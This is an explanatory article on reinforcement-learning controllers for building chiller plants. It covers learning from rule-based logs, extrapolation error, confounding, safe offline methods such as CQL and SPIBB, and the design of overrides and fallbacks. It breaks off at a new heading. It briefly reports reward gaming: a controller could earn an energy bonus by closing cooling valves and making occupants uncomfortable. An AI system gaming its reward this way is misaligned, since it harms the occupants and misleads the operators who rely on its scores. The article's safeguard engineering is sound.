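# Reinforcement learning for building energy control: training on logged data, live operation and human override

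## How buildings are controlled, and how a controller can learn from their logs

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses the results of past actions to learn which actions earn the most reward over time. In building energy control, the actions are settings for heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) equipment, and the reward is usually a score that rises as energy use falls. Space cooling alone accounts for around 10% of the world's electricity demand, according to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which reports live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane.

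Many large buildings already log their operation every few minutes, so a learning program can train on months of records before it controls anything. Once it takes control, an operator can override its decisions, and automatic checks can take control away from it. These safeguards are sensible, but they make trial results hard to interpret. If a trial ends with lower energy use and a comfortable building, the learned controller may have kept the building comfortable, the operators and automatic checks may have done so, or nothing may have happened that would have tested either.

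### A chiller plant and its rules

An example office building has a central chiller plant with two chillers, two cooling towers, and the pumps that connect them. Fans in the building blow warm room air across coils carrying cold water. The water absorbs heat, and moisture from the air condenses on the coils. The water returns at 55°F to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine that cools it to 45°F and transfers the heat to a second water loop. Pumps send the water in this loop, called condenser water, up to the towers on the roof, where fans and evaporation release the heat outdoors. Each chiller can deliver 500 tons of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW). A small server room on the ground floor depends on the same cold water as the offices.

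A building management system (BMS) reads the plant's sensors, stores the readings every five minutes and sends commands to the equipment. Many of those commands are setpoints, which are target values that a simpler controller underneath tries to hold. For example, the BMS sends a chilled-water setpoint of 45°F, and the chiller's own electronics adjust the compressor until the water leaves at that temperature. ASHRAE's *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from the American engineering society for heating and cooling, describes this kind of hierarchy, with local loops at the bottom that each hold a single setpoint. Supervisory control is the layer above, which chooses the setpoints. A learned controller can take over that layer and leave the local loops unchanged, as Luo and colleagues' did.

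In most plants, a fixed program of if-then rules, called the sequence of operations, handles supervisory control. The *Re-tuning Measure Guide* (2023) from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) gives rules that would suit the example plant. One lowers the chilled water temperature linearly from 48°F when the building's coil valves average 30% open to 42°F when they average 60%. Another keeps the condenser water about 5 to 12°F above the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach. In the guide's worked example for two 500-ton chillers, the second chiller starts when the load rises above 390 tons and stops when it falls below 360, with at least 30 minutes between switches.

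Each rule settles a trade-off. Warmer chilled water reduces the chiller's work by about 2% per degree Fahrenheit, according to PNNL's *Large Commercial Buildings* (2012), a set of training slides. But the coils then need more water to provide the same cooling, and pump power grows with roughly the cube of the flow, so 20% more water takes about 73% more pumping power. Colder condenser water also reduces the chiller's work, but the cooling tower fans use more power to produce it.

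Such rules are safe in the sense that an engineer can read them, they always produce the same output in the same conditions, and they already contain the equipment's limits. But they are rarely optimal, because the best combination of settings changes with the weather, the load and the condition of the machines, and no one can work through all the combinations by hand. Luo and colleagues counted about ten million combinations for their plant, even when they allowed only four values for each continuous setting.

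How much energy the rules waste is less clear. *Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)* (Deshpande, Casillas and colleagues, 2026) collects results from 17 buildings whose owners had only reprogrammed the rules for their air handlers to follow an industry guideline. The median saving was 18% of HVAC energy, and savings ranged from 2% to 49%, but the figures came from the projects themselves and nobody checked them independently. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando, 2026) uses simulation to compare good rules with near-optimal settings, found by trying every candidate in every hour. The remaining gain over the best rule was 1.3% in condenser-water control and 0.18% in chilled-water control, where two common reset rules did slightly worse than a constant setpoint. The gain was large, at 11.1% of cost, only when the plant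 had a tank for storing chilled water, which lets it cool now and use the cold later.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because one concerns air handlers and the other chillers, and only one comes from a real site rather than a simulated plant. Still, the most likely explanation for both is that many buildings run poor rules, and that replacing a poor rule can save far more than replacing a good one. A learned controller's savings are therefore hard to judge without knowing which rules it replaced.

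### The plant as a learning problem

RL treats supervisory control as a repeated choice. Every five minutes, the controller receives a state (the current readings), picks an action (a set of setpoints), and then gets a reward. Luo and colleagues used 50 of the 176 available readings as the state. Each action had 12 parts, including a temperature between 40 and 52°F for each chiller, the number of chillers and pumps to run, and the flow of condenser water. The reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes, so using less energy earned a higher reward.

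For the example plant, one row of training data could look like this (the numbers are invented, but they obey the rules above):

| Part of the row | Content |
|---|---|
| State at 14:05 | Outdoor wet-bulb 50°F; load 330 tons; coil valves 45% open on average; chilled water leaving at 45°F and returning at 55°F; one chiller running |
| Action | Chilled-water setpoint 45°F; condenser-water setpoint 57°F; one chiller |
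| Reward | −15, because the plant used 15 kWh between 14:05 and 14:10 |
| Next state, at 14:10 | Outdoor wet-bulb 50°F; load 334 tons; coil valves 46% open; chilled water at 45°F and 55°F; one chiller running |

Everything in a row except the reward comes from the BMS, and the reward is the negative of the metered energy use. A day yields 288 such rows. The action in each row must be the command the equipment received. If a row instead paired the controller's proposal with the results of someone else's command, the controller would learn to attribute those results to the wrong action. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), who built a learning controller for hotel cooling, record the executed command for this reason.

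A policy is any way of getting from a state to an action. The sequence of operations is a policy too, and because its choices fill the log, RL researchers call it the behaviour policy. The learner looks for one that earns more. Formally, it maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current five minutes, r₁ the reward for the next five, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

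The usual tool for this is the action-value function, Q(s, a), which is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. With an accurate Q, the controller can make the decision at 14:05 by comparing the values of the possible setpoints. Suppose that, over the next hour and without discounting, Q is −180 for a setpoint of 45°F and −176 for 46°F. The warmer setpoint would use 4 kWh less, because the chiller saves more energy than the pumps add. This comparison depends on Q being accurate for 46°F, but the old rules may never have tried that setpoint in those conditions, so an estimate learned from the log can be wrong.

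A controller rewarded only for saving energy could learn to turn the plant off, since that uses the least. Ali and colleagues set a bonus for unusually low consumption to zero because a controller could have earned it by closing the cooling valve and making the building uncomfortable. The problem therefore also needs constraints. Some limit the controller's actions, such as a minimum chiller setpoint of 40°F, and software can guarantee these by never sending a command that breaks them. Others limit later sensor readings, such as a server room temperature that must stay below 80°F. The controller cannot guarantee these, because meeting them depends on a prediction and on the weather. Luo and colleagues worked with 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings.

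An alternative is to write the constraints into the reward. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a case study from an Australian university, the controller receives a large negative reward until it meets each constraint, in an order that experts chose, and a smaller one for switching chillers often. This approach is simpler to train, but a penalty only discourages violations, so if the weights are wrong, the controller can still get a higher reward by violating a constraint.

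### Learning from the log and learning live

Offline RL learns a policy from a fixed log, with no new interaction with the building. Online RL learns from its own actions while it runs the plant, which requires some exploration, meaning that it tries settings whose results are uncertain. Offline-to-online training learns a policy from the log and then uses it to run the building, where the policy may stay fixed or keep changing as new data arrive. This is attractive for an occupied building because the controller has already had some training before its actions affect the occupants.

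The main alternative, model predictive control, uses an explicit model of the building and forecasts of weather and load to work out the best sequence of settings at every step. RL can work without that model. It needs heavy computation during learning but less in real time, because a controller like the one in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022) then only has to evaluate its policy.

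### How much authority the controller gets

The same trained policy can have very different powers over a building, and what a trial can prove depends on which powers it had.

In shadow mode, the controller receives live data and logs the actions it proposes without carrying them out. Ali and colleagues have run their controller this way on 104 hotel cooling units since September 2026. The existing controls still operate the units, so guest comfort is not evidence that the new controller works.

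With operator-executed advice, the controller recommends a setpoint and a person decides whether to enter it. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, mention this as an option for owners whose policies or operations restrict automated control. Some of the learned choices now reach the plant, but only those an operator accepts.

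Under direct control with override, the controller writes setpoints to the BMS itself, and a person can replace those setpoints or switch the controller off. For example, the controller might send 47°F at 14:05, and an operator who knows the conference floor fills up at 14:30 might change it to 44°F.

When a direct controller keeps learning, its policy changes while it runs. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day on all the data collected up to then and let it explore in 5% of its decisions. People could still override it, but an operator who had come to trust one day's policy was supervising a different one the next day.

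The difference between override and fallback matters when asking what kept a building safe. An override is a person's decision to disable the controller, while a fallback is the automatic return to the rule-based controller when a check fails. In Luo and colleagues' trials, staff on either side could override the controller if its recommendations made them uncomfortable. The plant also fell back to its rules automatically if the controller broke a constraint by more than the tolerable amount or failed to produce any action. A fallback can only catch failures for which somebody wrote a check and installed a sensor. People can override the controller in response to any problem they notice, but there may be nobody watching at three in the morning.

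### What can go wrong, and how late it shows

If the learned controller sets the chilled water too warm, the pumps speed up to compensate until they reach full speed. The air handlers then cannot hold their temperature, and the rooms become uncomfortable. In the plant that Zhao and colleagues simulated, this began above about 8°C (46°F). Humidity control can fail earlier. A coil dries the air only while it is cold enough for moisture to condense on it, so slightly warm water may keep a room at its set temperature while the air becomes clammy. A controller whose constraints cover only temperature would register no violation.

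Poor control can also harm the machines. Short-cycling, or switching a chiller on and off in quick succession, wears it out, so Luo and colleagues allowed each machine to cycle no more than once every two hours. Starting an extra chiller too early, when the temperature gap between the two water loops is large, can push the compressors into surge, an unstable state in which refrigerant flows backwards. An abrupt setpoint change can trip a chiller off even when the new setpoint is well chosen, so PNNL advises raising the chilled-water setpoint half a degree at a time.

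Data centres leave the least room for error. In November 2025, a cooling failure at one in Aurora, Illinois, took down the markets of the exchange operator CME Group for more than ten hours. Staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, according to the owner's statement in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). Carrier Management (2025), citing a confidential report that Bloomberg reviewed, says the change to the towers was made the day before and the first attempts at a remedy made the problem worse. Industry executives also pointed to the lack of automation that could override human lapses. The outage is relevant to any design that assumes the operator is the safe component.

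Most of a building responds slowly because walls, floors, furniture and the water in the pipes store heat. In a room model that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues use as an illustration, a change reaches 63% of its final effect after about 90 minutes. If a bad setpoint would eventually make such a room 4°F too warm, the room warms by at most 0.2°F in the first five minutes, which nobody would notice, and by about 2°F in the first hour. An operator who spots the trend early has plenty of time to restore the old setpoint before anyone complains.

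The same delay makes the mistake hard to notice. During that hour the controller makes twelve more decisions, the first few based on room temperatures that look normal. After the setpoint is corrected, the room still needs roughly another hour to lose half of the excess. The learner has the same trouble as the operator. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) explains that hidden thermal storage delays the effects of actions and that the sensors reveal this storage only in part.

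The delay also differs between settings. In Luo and colleagues' plant, a change in water flow took effect within about five minutes, but switching off a chiller committed the plant for two hours, and the controller would have had to know that the remaining chillers could carry the load for that long. Their model predicted 15 minutes ahead, and they left the number of chillers to hand-written rules.

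## What the log of a rule-based controller can and cannot teach

The example plant's BMS stores about 105,000 rows a year, but they record very few different decisions. Under PNNL's rule, the chilled-water setpoint is 45°F whenever the coil valves average 45% open. A year may include thousands of such rows, all with the same setpoint. The log therefore shows in detail how the plant behaves at 45°F in those conditions, but not how it would behave at 46°F.

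The simplest case is a deterministic rule, which always takes the same action in the same state. Real logs are messier because operators override the rules and engineers occasionally rewrite them.

### Guessing the value of untried setpoints

A common way to learn the action-value function Q is to go through the log many times and move the estimate for each row towards a target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

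Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over every action a′ available there. For the 14:00 row, the target is the reward for those five minutes plus the value of the best setpoint at 14:05. To find the best setpoint, the algorithm has to compare several that nobody has tried in that state. A neural network still estimates a value for each of them by extrapolating from the rows it trained on. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting errors in these estimates extrapolation error.

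Suppose the values at 14:05 are as follows, in kWh over the next hour (the numbers are invented, but 45°F and 46°F have the same true values as before):

| Setpoint | True value | Error of the guess | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44°F | −185 | −10 | −195 |
| 45°F (the rule's choice) | −180 | 0 | −180 |
| 46°F | −176 | +3 | −173 |
| 47°F | −178 | −18 | −196 |
| 48°F | −190 | +25 | −165 |

The errors average zero, so the guesses are not biased as a group, but taking the maximum selects 48°F, whose value is overestimated the most. By its own estimates, the controller would save 15 kWh compared with the rule, but it would actually use 10 kWh more. The error also spreads to earlier times. The target for 14:00 now contains −165 where the true best is −176, so the estimate for 14:00 becomes 11 too high, and the next pass carries this error back to 13:55.

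An online learner makes the same kind of mistake, but it then tries 48°F and corrects the mistake using the meter reading, which an offline learner can't do.

The effect is large in experiments. Fujimoto and his coauthors trained a standard algorithm on a simulated one-legged robot, using the same data that another copy was collecting as it learned. The copy that only received the data did much worse in every trial. They also trained the algorithm on a log from a single trained expert, the case most like a building's log. The algorithm soon chose actions other than the expert's because it overestimated their value, and its estimates diverged.

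*Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in simulations of a mixed-use building and a data centre. Two standard algorithms did well when trained on the log of a controller that had explored widely while learning. They did badly when trained on the log of an already trained controller that added random noise to 10% of its decisions, whereas a fixed rule adds no random noise.

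### When the log points to the wrong cause

Extrapolation error comes from missing rows. A log can also mislead where it has plenty of rows, because the rule chose each setpoint in response to conditions that affect energy use themselves. Statisticians call this confounding. Here is an invented example:

| | Setpoint | Load | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot days | 44°F | 500 tons | 300 kW |
| Mild days | 46°F | 300 tons | 200 kW |

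In this example, raising the setpoint by 1°F saves only 5 kW at equal load. A controller could wrongly learn from the log that it saves 50 kW, because power is 100 kW lower when the setpoint is 2°F higher. The setpoint accounts for 10 kW of that difference, and the other 90 kW arises because the building needs less cooling on mild days. On a hot day, a controller that had made this error would raise the setpoint to 46°F and predict power use of 200 kW. Actual use would be 290 kW, and some rooms might become too warm.

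The usual statistical remedy is to compare rows with the same load. That doesn't work here, because the rule always chooses the same setpoint at the same load. With P for power in kW, T for the setpoint in °F and L for the load in tons, all three of these formulas fit the log perfectly:

- P = 2,500 − 50T
- P = 295 + 0.45L − 5T
- P = 50 + 0.5L

Only the formula with 5T is true. Ten more years of the same log would not help a learner find it, because the other two formulas would still fit. Which one it arrives at depends on the details of its training. The formula without T ignores the setpoint, and some models in Luo and colleagues' live trials did ignore their action inputs. A surrogate model, a fast stand-in for the plant that engineers fit to the plant's log, can even reverse cause and effect.

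Operator overrides add variation to the log, but that variation is rarely independent of the load. If an operator lowers the chilled-water setpoint whenever a conference is about to start, and no sensor records the conference, the rows with colder water will also have higher loads in the following hour. A learning algorithm will then attribute the extra power use to the setpoint. Isolating the setpoint's effect requires changes that are unrelated to the load, such as randomly chosen ones.

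### Keeping the policy close to the log

Most offline RL methods deal with extrapolation error by making untried actions less attractive. They don't deal with confounding.

The simplest of them is TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu (2021) proposed in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It takes an existing algorithm, TD3, and adds a term for behaviour cloning, which means imitating the logged controller. The policy π maximises the average, over the rows of the log, of

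λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the logged action and π(s) is the action the new policy would take in the same state. The first term rewards a high estimated value, and the second penalises distance from what the old controller did. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of Q, so that the balance doesn't depend on the units of the reward. TD3 itself also keeps two value estimates and uses the smaller, which reduces overestimation before the imitation term does anything, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

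In the example, suppose the range from 40 to 52°F is scaled to run from −1 to 1, so that one degree is a sixth of a unit, and the average size of Q is 180. Compared with the rule's 45°F, a setpoint of 48°F gains 0.21 for its supposed saving and loses 0.25 for its distance from the rule. A setpoint of 46°F gains 0.10 and loses 0.03. The policy therefore settles near 46°F, which is in fact the best choice. The penalty works here because the guesses in the table happen to be better close to the logged setpoint, which is plausible in a real plant but not guaranteed. The penalty also depends only on the difference in degrees, although one degree can matter far more on a humid day than on a dry one.

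Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the value estimates instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, fit Q by minimising

α × [average Q of the new policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions] + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

The last part is the ordinary fit to the targets. The part in square brackets lowers the values of actions the new policy favours and raises those of actions in the log, so an action keeps a high value only if the log supports it. Kumar and his coauthors prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is very probably no higher than its true value. This guarantee would be useful to a building owner, because the controller should then perform at least as well as estimated.

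However, the proof assumes that the logged controller had some chance of taking every action in every logged state, and a deterministic rule takes only one action in each state. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the gap between CQL's estimate and the true value as a chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's choices differ from the logged ones. If the new policy always chooses 46°F in some state, the divergence is 1 when half the logged rows for that state have 46°F, 19 when 5% do, and infinite when none do. In practice a neural network keeps the numbers finite, so CQL still runs on such a log, but the theorem no longer applies to the result.

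Another approach is to train several models of the plant and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, u. The learner then replaces the reward r with r − λu, where λ sets how much the uncertainty counts. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in simulations that the most cautious policy did best when the live task matched the log, and the least cautious did best when the task had changed. A building owner rarely knows in advance which case will apply. Disagreement is also a poor detector of confounding, because models that share a log and a training method may all arrive at the same wrong formula, which keeps the penalty small where the error is large.

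### Why performance can drop when online learning begins

Freezing the policy after offline training leaves its estimates wrong but stable, while letting it keep learning in the building can make its performance drop before it improves. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes this drop to distribution shift: the states and actions the controller now encounters differ from those in the log.

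Caution during offline training can make the drop worse. Suppose the rule's true value in some state is −180, and CQL has pushed all its estimates for that state down to about −260. The controller begins to explore, tries 50°F and gets −210. That is worse than the rule but better than the estimates of −260, so the policy moves towards 50°F. It recovers only once new data have raised the other estimates to a realistic level.

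Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, saw this happen in a simulated robot task. CQL lost what it had learned offline, and its recovery coincided with the period in which its estimates rose to their true range. Their remedy changes one term of CQL. Where CQL pushes down Q(s, a) for the new policy's actions, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) pushes down

max(Q(s, a), V(s))

where V(s) is the true value of a reference policy, normally the one that produced the log. Once Q falls below V, the maximum no longer depends on Q, and the pushing stops. In the example, the estimates would stay near −180 or above, and a result of −210 would not look attractive. Cal-QL did better than earlier methods on 9 of 11 benchmark tasks, although with neural networks the floor holds only on average and not in every state.

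This method suits buildings unusually well because the rule-based controller has already run for years. Adding up its logged rewards gives a direct estimate of the reference value, which is hard to estimate for a policy nobody has run.

How long a drop in performance lasts matters as much as how deep it is. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) includes a simulated robot whose performance fell sharply when online learning began, then recovered and ended above its starting level after a million steps. At one step every five minutes, a million steps would take nine and a half years. The comparison is rough, because a building controller can do far more computation between steps than these benchmarks do. Even so, a dip that is harmless in a simulator could last a whole cooling season in an office.

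In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and Precup (2026) studied learners that no longer have the original log. If such a learner keeps imitating its data, it ends up imitating its own few recent actions and quickly forgets the behaviour it learned from the log. Freezing the part of the network that had learned that behaviour improved results substantially. In a building, it is easier to avoid the problem by keeping the log.

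Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule for what online learning should preserve. It should stay close to the pretrained policy if that policy performs better than the average recorded in the log, and keep the old data in the training mix if the log average is better. Results matched the rule in 45 of 63 simulated settings and were the opposite in 3. Li, Ni and colleagues measure the drop in performance as the worst performance at any point during online learning minus the better of the two starting levels. For an occupied building, this is more useful than the final score, which most papers compare. But to apply the rule, an owner has to know whether the new policy beats the old one before running it, and a log from the old one may not show this.

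### What copying the baseline guarantees

A more cautious approach is to change the rule's decisions only where the log has enough evidence. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, call their version SPIBB. It is easiest to follow in the tabular case, where the states and actions form a finite list and the algorithm can count how often each pair occurs. Write N(s, a) for that count and π_b for the baseline, here the rule-based controller. SPIBB sets a threshold N∧ and requires

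π(a|s) = π_b(a|s) whenever N(s, a) < N∧

The new policy takes each rarely tried action exactly as often as the baseline did. It gives all the remaining probability to the well-tried action with the highest estimated value.

Suppose a state occurs 1,000 times in the log, with 45°F chosen in 900 rows, 46°F in 80 and 47°F in 20, and the threshold is 50 rows. Because 47°F falls below the threshold, SPIBB keeps its logged probability of 2%. It assigns the other 98% to whichever of 45°F and 46°F has the higher estimated value. If that is 46°F, the new policy chooses it 98% of the time.

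For a deterministic rule that chose 45°F in all 1,000 rows, the same steps return 45°F. Every other setpoint has a count of zero, so SPIBB copies the baseline's probability for it, which is also zero. That leaves 100% for 45°F, the only well-tried action. If the state had occurred only 10 times, 45°F would also fall below the threshold, and SPIBB would copy its baseline probability of 100%. The same holds in every state in the log, so the algorithm returns the rule it started with.

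It is reasonable for SPIBB to keep to the rule, because the log contains no evidence that any other setpoint is better. An algorithm that departs from the rule must be relying on something outside the log. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that, in practice, the offline methods of the time failed to outperform a single behaviour policy when trained only on its data.

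The result holds only if the state includes everything the rule reads. If an engineer leaves out the coil valves, the log will seem to contain both 44°F and 46°F setpoints in the same conditions, even though the valves differed. SPIBB would then count both setpoints as well tried and choose between them using confounded data, which is worse than having no variation in the log.

When there is real variation, SPIBB does come with a guarantee. With probability 1 − δ, the new policy performs no worse than the baseline, within a tolerance ζ. But the number of observations that this takes is enormous. Laroche and his coauthors start from an earlier result, which requires every state-action pair to occur at least

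N∧ = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × log(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)

times, where V is the largest possible return, S the number of states and A the number of actions. For 50 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, a tolerance of a tenth of V and 95% confidence, this comes to about 14 million observations of each pair. At one every five minutes, a single pair would take more than 130 years.

SPIBB relaxes the requirement by treating N∧ as a setting. In tests with 50 states and 4 actions, Laroche and his coauthors set it to 10, at which the theorem would permit a loss larger than V. The safety they observed is therefore an experimental result, though still a good one. They judged each method by the average of its worst 1% of runs, and only the SPIBB methods remained safe by that measure when the baseline was already strong. Ordinary learning sometimes produced disastrous policies even from large logs, because the baseline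 took some actions so rarely that the log contained only one or two examples of them, which happened to look good.

### Where new information can come from

Improvement on a deterministic rule needs variation in the log, knowledge from physics, or new experiments.

Random variation in the logged actions helps training even when it makes the logged controller slightly worse. Wang and his coauthors generated logs from a well-trained controller and added different amounts of noise to its actions. CQL learned more from logs with moderate noise than from nearly perfect ones. With the smallest noise, disturbing 20% of the decisions gave the best results in the data centre, while the best share in the mixed-use building was between 30% and 50%. About 100,000 rows were enough, or roughly two years of the data centre's operation. However, an ordinary building's log is unlikely to contain random noise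 on a fifth of its decisions.

The *B2RL* benchmark (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the log matters. It includes a year of real data from 15 university rooms, as well as simulated logs. In the simulations, a score of 0 means acting at random and 100 means matching an expert controller. When trained on the expert's own logs, CQL scored between 99 and 100 in all six simulated environments, and none of the four methods tested exceeded 100. The methods could copy the expert but not improve on it, as the tabular argument predicts.

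Plain imitation of the expert scored below a random policy in four of the six environments. A neural network trained to imitate a deterministic rule may not reproduce it exactly, although a table of counts does.

Knowledge of physics can fill gaps in the log. In the confounding example, three formulas fitted the data equally well. An engineer who knows that a chiller saves about 2% of its power per degree would expect a saving of roughly 6 kW per degree when the chiller draws 300 kW, minus a little for extra pumping. This rules out the estimates of 50 kW and zero without new measurements. However, the learner may reproduce any errors in the physical model.

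The remaining option is to experiment, and a small experiment can be fairly safe. Suppose an operator lets the controller choose at random between setpoints of 44°F and 46°F at a given load. The true difference in power use is 10 kW, and power fluctuates by about 20 kW for other reasons. Measuring the difference to within about 2 kW would take 200 independent readings at each setpoint. Five-minute rows are not independent, because the building stores heat. If each reading takes two hours, the experiment needs 800 hours, or about a month at that load. It would compare only two values of one setpoint in one set of conditions, while each action of Luo and colleagues' controller had 12 parts.

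### Testing a policy without running it

An owner wants to know how well a new policy works before it controls the building. Estimating this from the log is called offline policy evaluation, and the gaps in the log that limit learning also limit this estimate.

Importance sampling, a standard method, estimates a new policy's results by reweighting the logged ones. Each logged decision gets a weight equal to the probability that the new policy would make it, divided by the probability that the old policy would. If the rule always chose 45°F and the new policy always chooses 46°F, every weight is zero and the log provides no information about the new policy's results.

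With some variation in the old controller's choices, the method works in principle, but the weights multiply over successive decisions. Suppose the old controller made the new policy's choice half the time, independently at each step. The chance that it did so for a whole hour, or 12 decisions, is 1 in 4,096. A year has 8,760 hours, so only about two would match the new policy throughout. Laroche and his coauthors cite a proof that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the period.

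Other methods use a learned value function or a learned model of the plant, which again means guessing about untried setpoints. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup prove that, in an environment without randomness, a log allows an exact evaluation of a policy, whatever the reward, only if the policy never leaves the state-action pairs in the log. If the log comes from a deterministic rule, that rule is the only policy that meets this condition.

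A good score on unseen data does not solve this problem. Engineers often train a model on eleven months of the log and test it on the twelfth, but the same rule was in control that month, so all three formulas in the confounding example would predict it perfectly. The test shows that the model can forecast the plant under the old controller, not that it can forecast what happens when the setpoint changes.

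Choosing when to stop training is also a problem. Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of policies trained offline varies widely between test episodes and between points in training, even when the average is good. They said this called into question the use of such methods where safety is critical. A simulation study can test the policy from every stage of training and report the best result, which a building owner can't do. Wang and his coauthors did this, so their figures show what a log could yield if someone already knew which policy to pick.

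### Which guarantees hold in a real building

The theorems above assume that the probabilities of the plant's responses to a given action in a given state never change. Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings*, note that buildings violate this assumption because valves stick, pumps fail, equipment wears out, and the weather and the number of occupants change abruptly. In their tests on a data-driven model of a campus building, a controller that stayed fixed lost performance significantly over time. They therefore retrain the model and the policy regularly on recent data. This assumes that change is slow enough for retraining to keep up, which is reasonable for gradual wear but not for a sudden pump failure.

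The theorems also assume that the state contains everything relevant to the future, but a building's sensors miss part of its stored heat. The usual remedy is to give the controller a history of readings. Wang and his coauthors tested this with controllers trained in a simulator. In the mixed-use building, under weather not included in training, the rule-based controller let temperatures leave their target range 35% of the time. The learned controller without a history did so 46% of the time and used more power than the rule. When the learned controller received the last 20 readings, violations fell to 28% and it used 12% less power than the rule. A history still omits some relevant information, and it makes exact counts useless because no two histories of 20 readings are the same. SPIBB then has to estimate its counts from similar states, and the proof no longer applies directly.

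Even if all the assumptions held, the SPIBB and CQL guarantees would apply only to average reward. A policy that is "no worse than the baseline" could save energy on most days and still overheat the server room on the hottest afternoon of the year, if the penalty for overheating were small enough.

If a log contains only one action per state, it cannot show that another action is better. This holds even if the equipment changes or some heat is unmeasured. Limits on commands also still apply in those cases, because they don't depend on what the controller has learned.

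## How override and automatic fallback are built

A limit on commands protects a building only if software enforces it, and that software must keep working when the learned controller fails. In a careful installation, each proposed setpoint must pass several checks before it reaches the equipment, and further checks run on the plant afterwards.

### One command on its way to the chiller

Suppose that at 14:05 the example plant has one chiller running with a chilled-water setpoint of 45°F, and the policy proposes 50°F. (The numbers here are invented unless a source is named.)

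The simplest check compares the proposal with fixed bounds, here 42 and 48°F. The software can reject a value outside the bounds or move it to the nearest bound, in this case 48°F. A rate clamp then limits the change per step. If it allows half a degree every five minutes, the command becomes 45.5°F. The plant keeps running, but with a setpoint that the policy may never have evaluated. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by building the limits into the search. They set a smallest and a largest allowed step for each continuous setting, and their controller compared only candidates that met the limits.

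The same clamp can slow recovery if it also applies when the water needs to get colder. Going from 48 to 44°F then takes eight steps, the last 35 minutes after the first. A designer may therefore allow faster decreases, as long as they don't trip the chiller.

A minimum hold time creates a similar conflict. If the second chiller stopped at 13:20 and must stay off for two hours, it can't restart until 15:20. The hold protects the compressor, but if the load jumps at 14:30, the building needs that chiller. Someone has to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

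The next check uses a prediction. Luo and colleagues trained ten neural networks to predict each constrained sensor reading and rejected any action that failed the test

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ the standard deviation across the networks, u the limit, and α was set to 1. With a limit of 48°F and an average prediction of 47.2°F, an action passes if σ is 0.5 and fails if it is 1.0. Disagreement between the networks widens the safety margin, but an error that all ten share doesn't.

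The command then goes from the remote server to the building, where the BMS checks it again. In Luo and colleagues' plants, the BMS could modify an action before passing it to the equipment. A second check is useful even if both checks use the same limits, because one mistake in the remote software can affect both the policy and its checks. For example, Luo and colleagues found sensors whose units differed from those in the constraint definitions.

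Enforcing limits outside the policy can make learning harder. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an energy storage system in which a low-level controller kept the system within its limits by adjusting the agent's actions. But the agent received too little feedback during training, so its developers also added penalties to the reward.

Once the command has taken effect, a violation monitor checks sensor readings and ends learned control if one is too far outside its limits or stays outside them for too long. The tolerances should be loose enough that a door left open for a minute does not trigger the fallback, but tight enough that the fallback starts before people complain.

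A communication watchdog triggers the fallback when commands stop arriving. It is a timer that restarts with every message and runs out if none comes in time. Johnson Controls' *Network occupancy override timeout* (2024) describes one in the company's equipment controllers. If the building system doesn't write to the occupancy point within the timeout, 15 minutes by default, the equipment reverts to its occupied state. This keeps any occupants comfortable, though it may waste energy if the building is empty.

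VOLTTRON, an open-source platform for building-control software, can send a regular signal to show that it is running. According to its *Heartbeat Signal*, the platform writes alternating ones and zeros to a chosen point, and the device should "ideally" resume normal operation when they stop. The device must be programmed to do this. Because the signal shows only that the platform is running, it can continue after a policy on another server has crashed and left the setpoint frozen. A safer watchdog checks the age of the policy's last command.

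Finally, an operator needs a switch that works without the remote server and hands over control smoothly, with the setpoint moving gradually from its current value to the one the rules choose. PNNL's rule requires at least 30 minutes between switching chillers on or off. If that timer starts from zero at the handover, the second chiller may stay off for half an hour however hot the building is. The BMS can avoid this by running the rules in the background during learned control, with timers that follow what the machines did.

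### Which command wins

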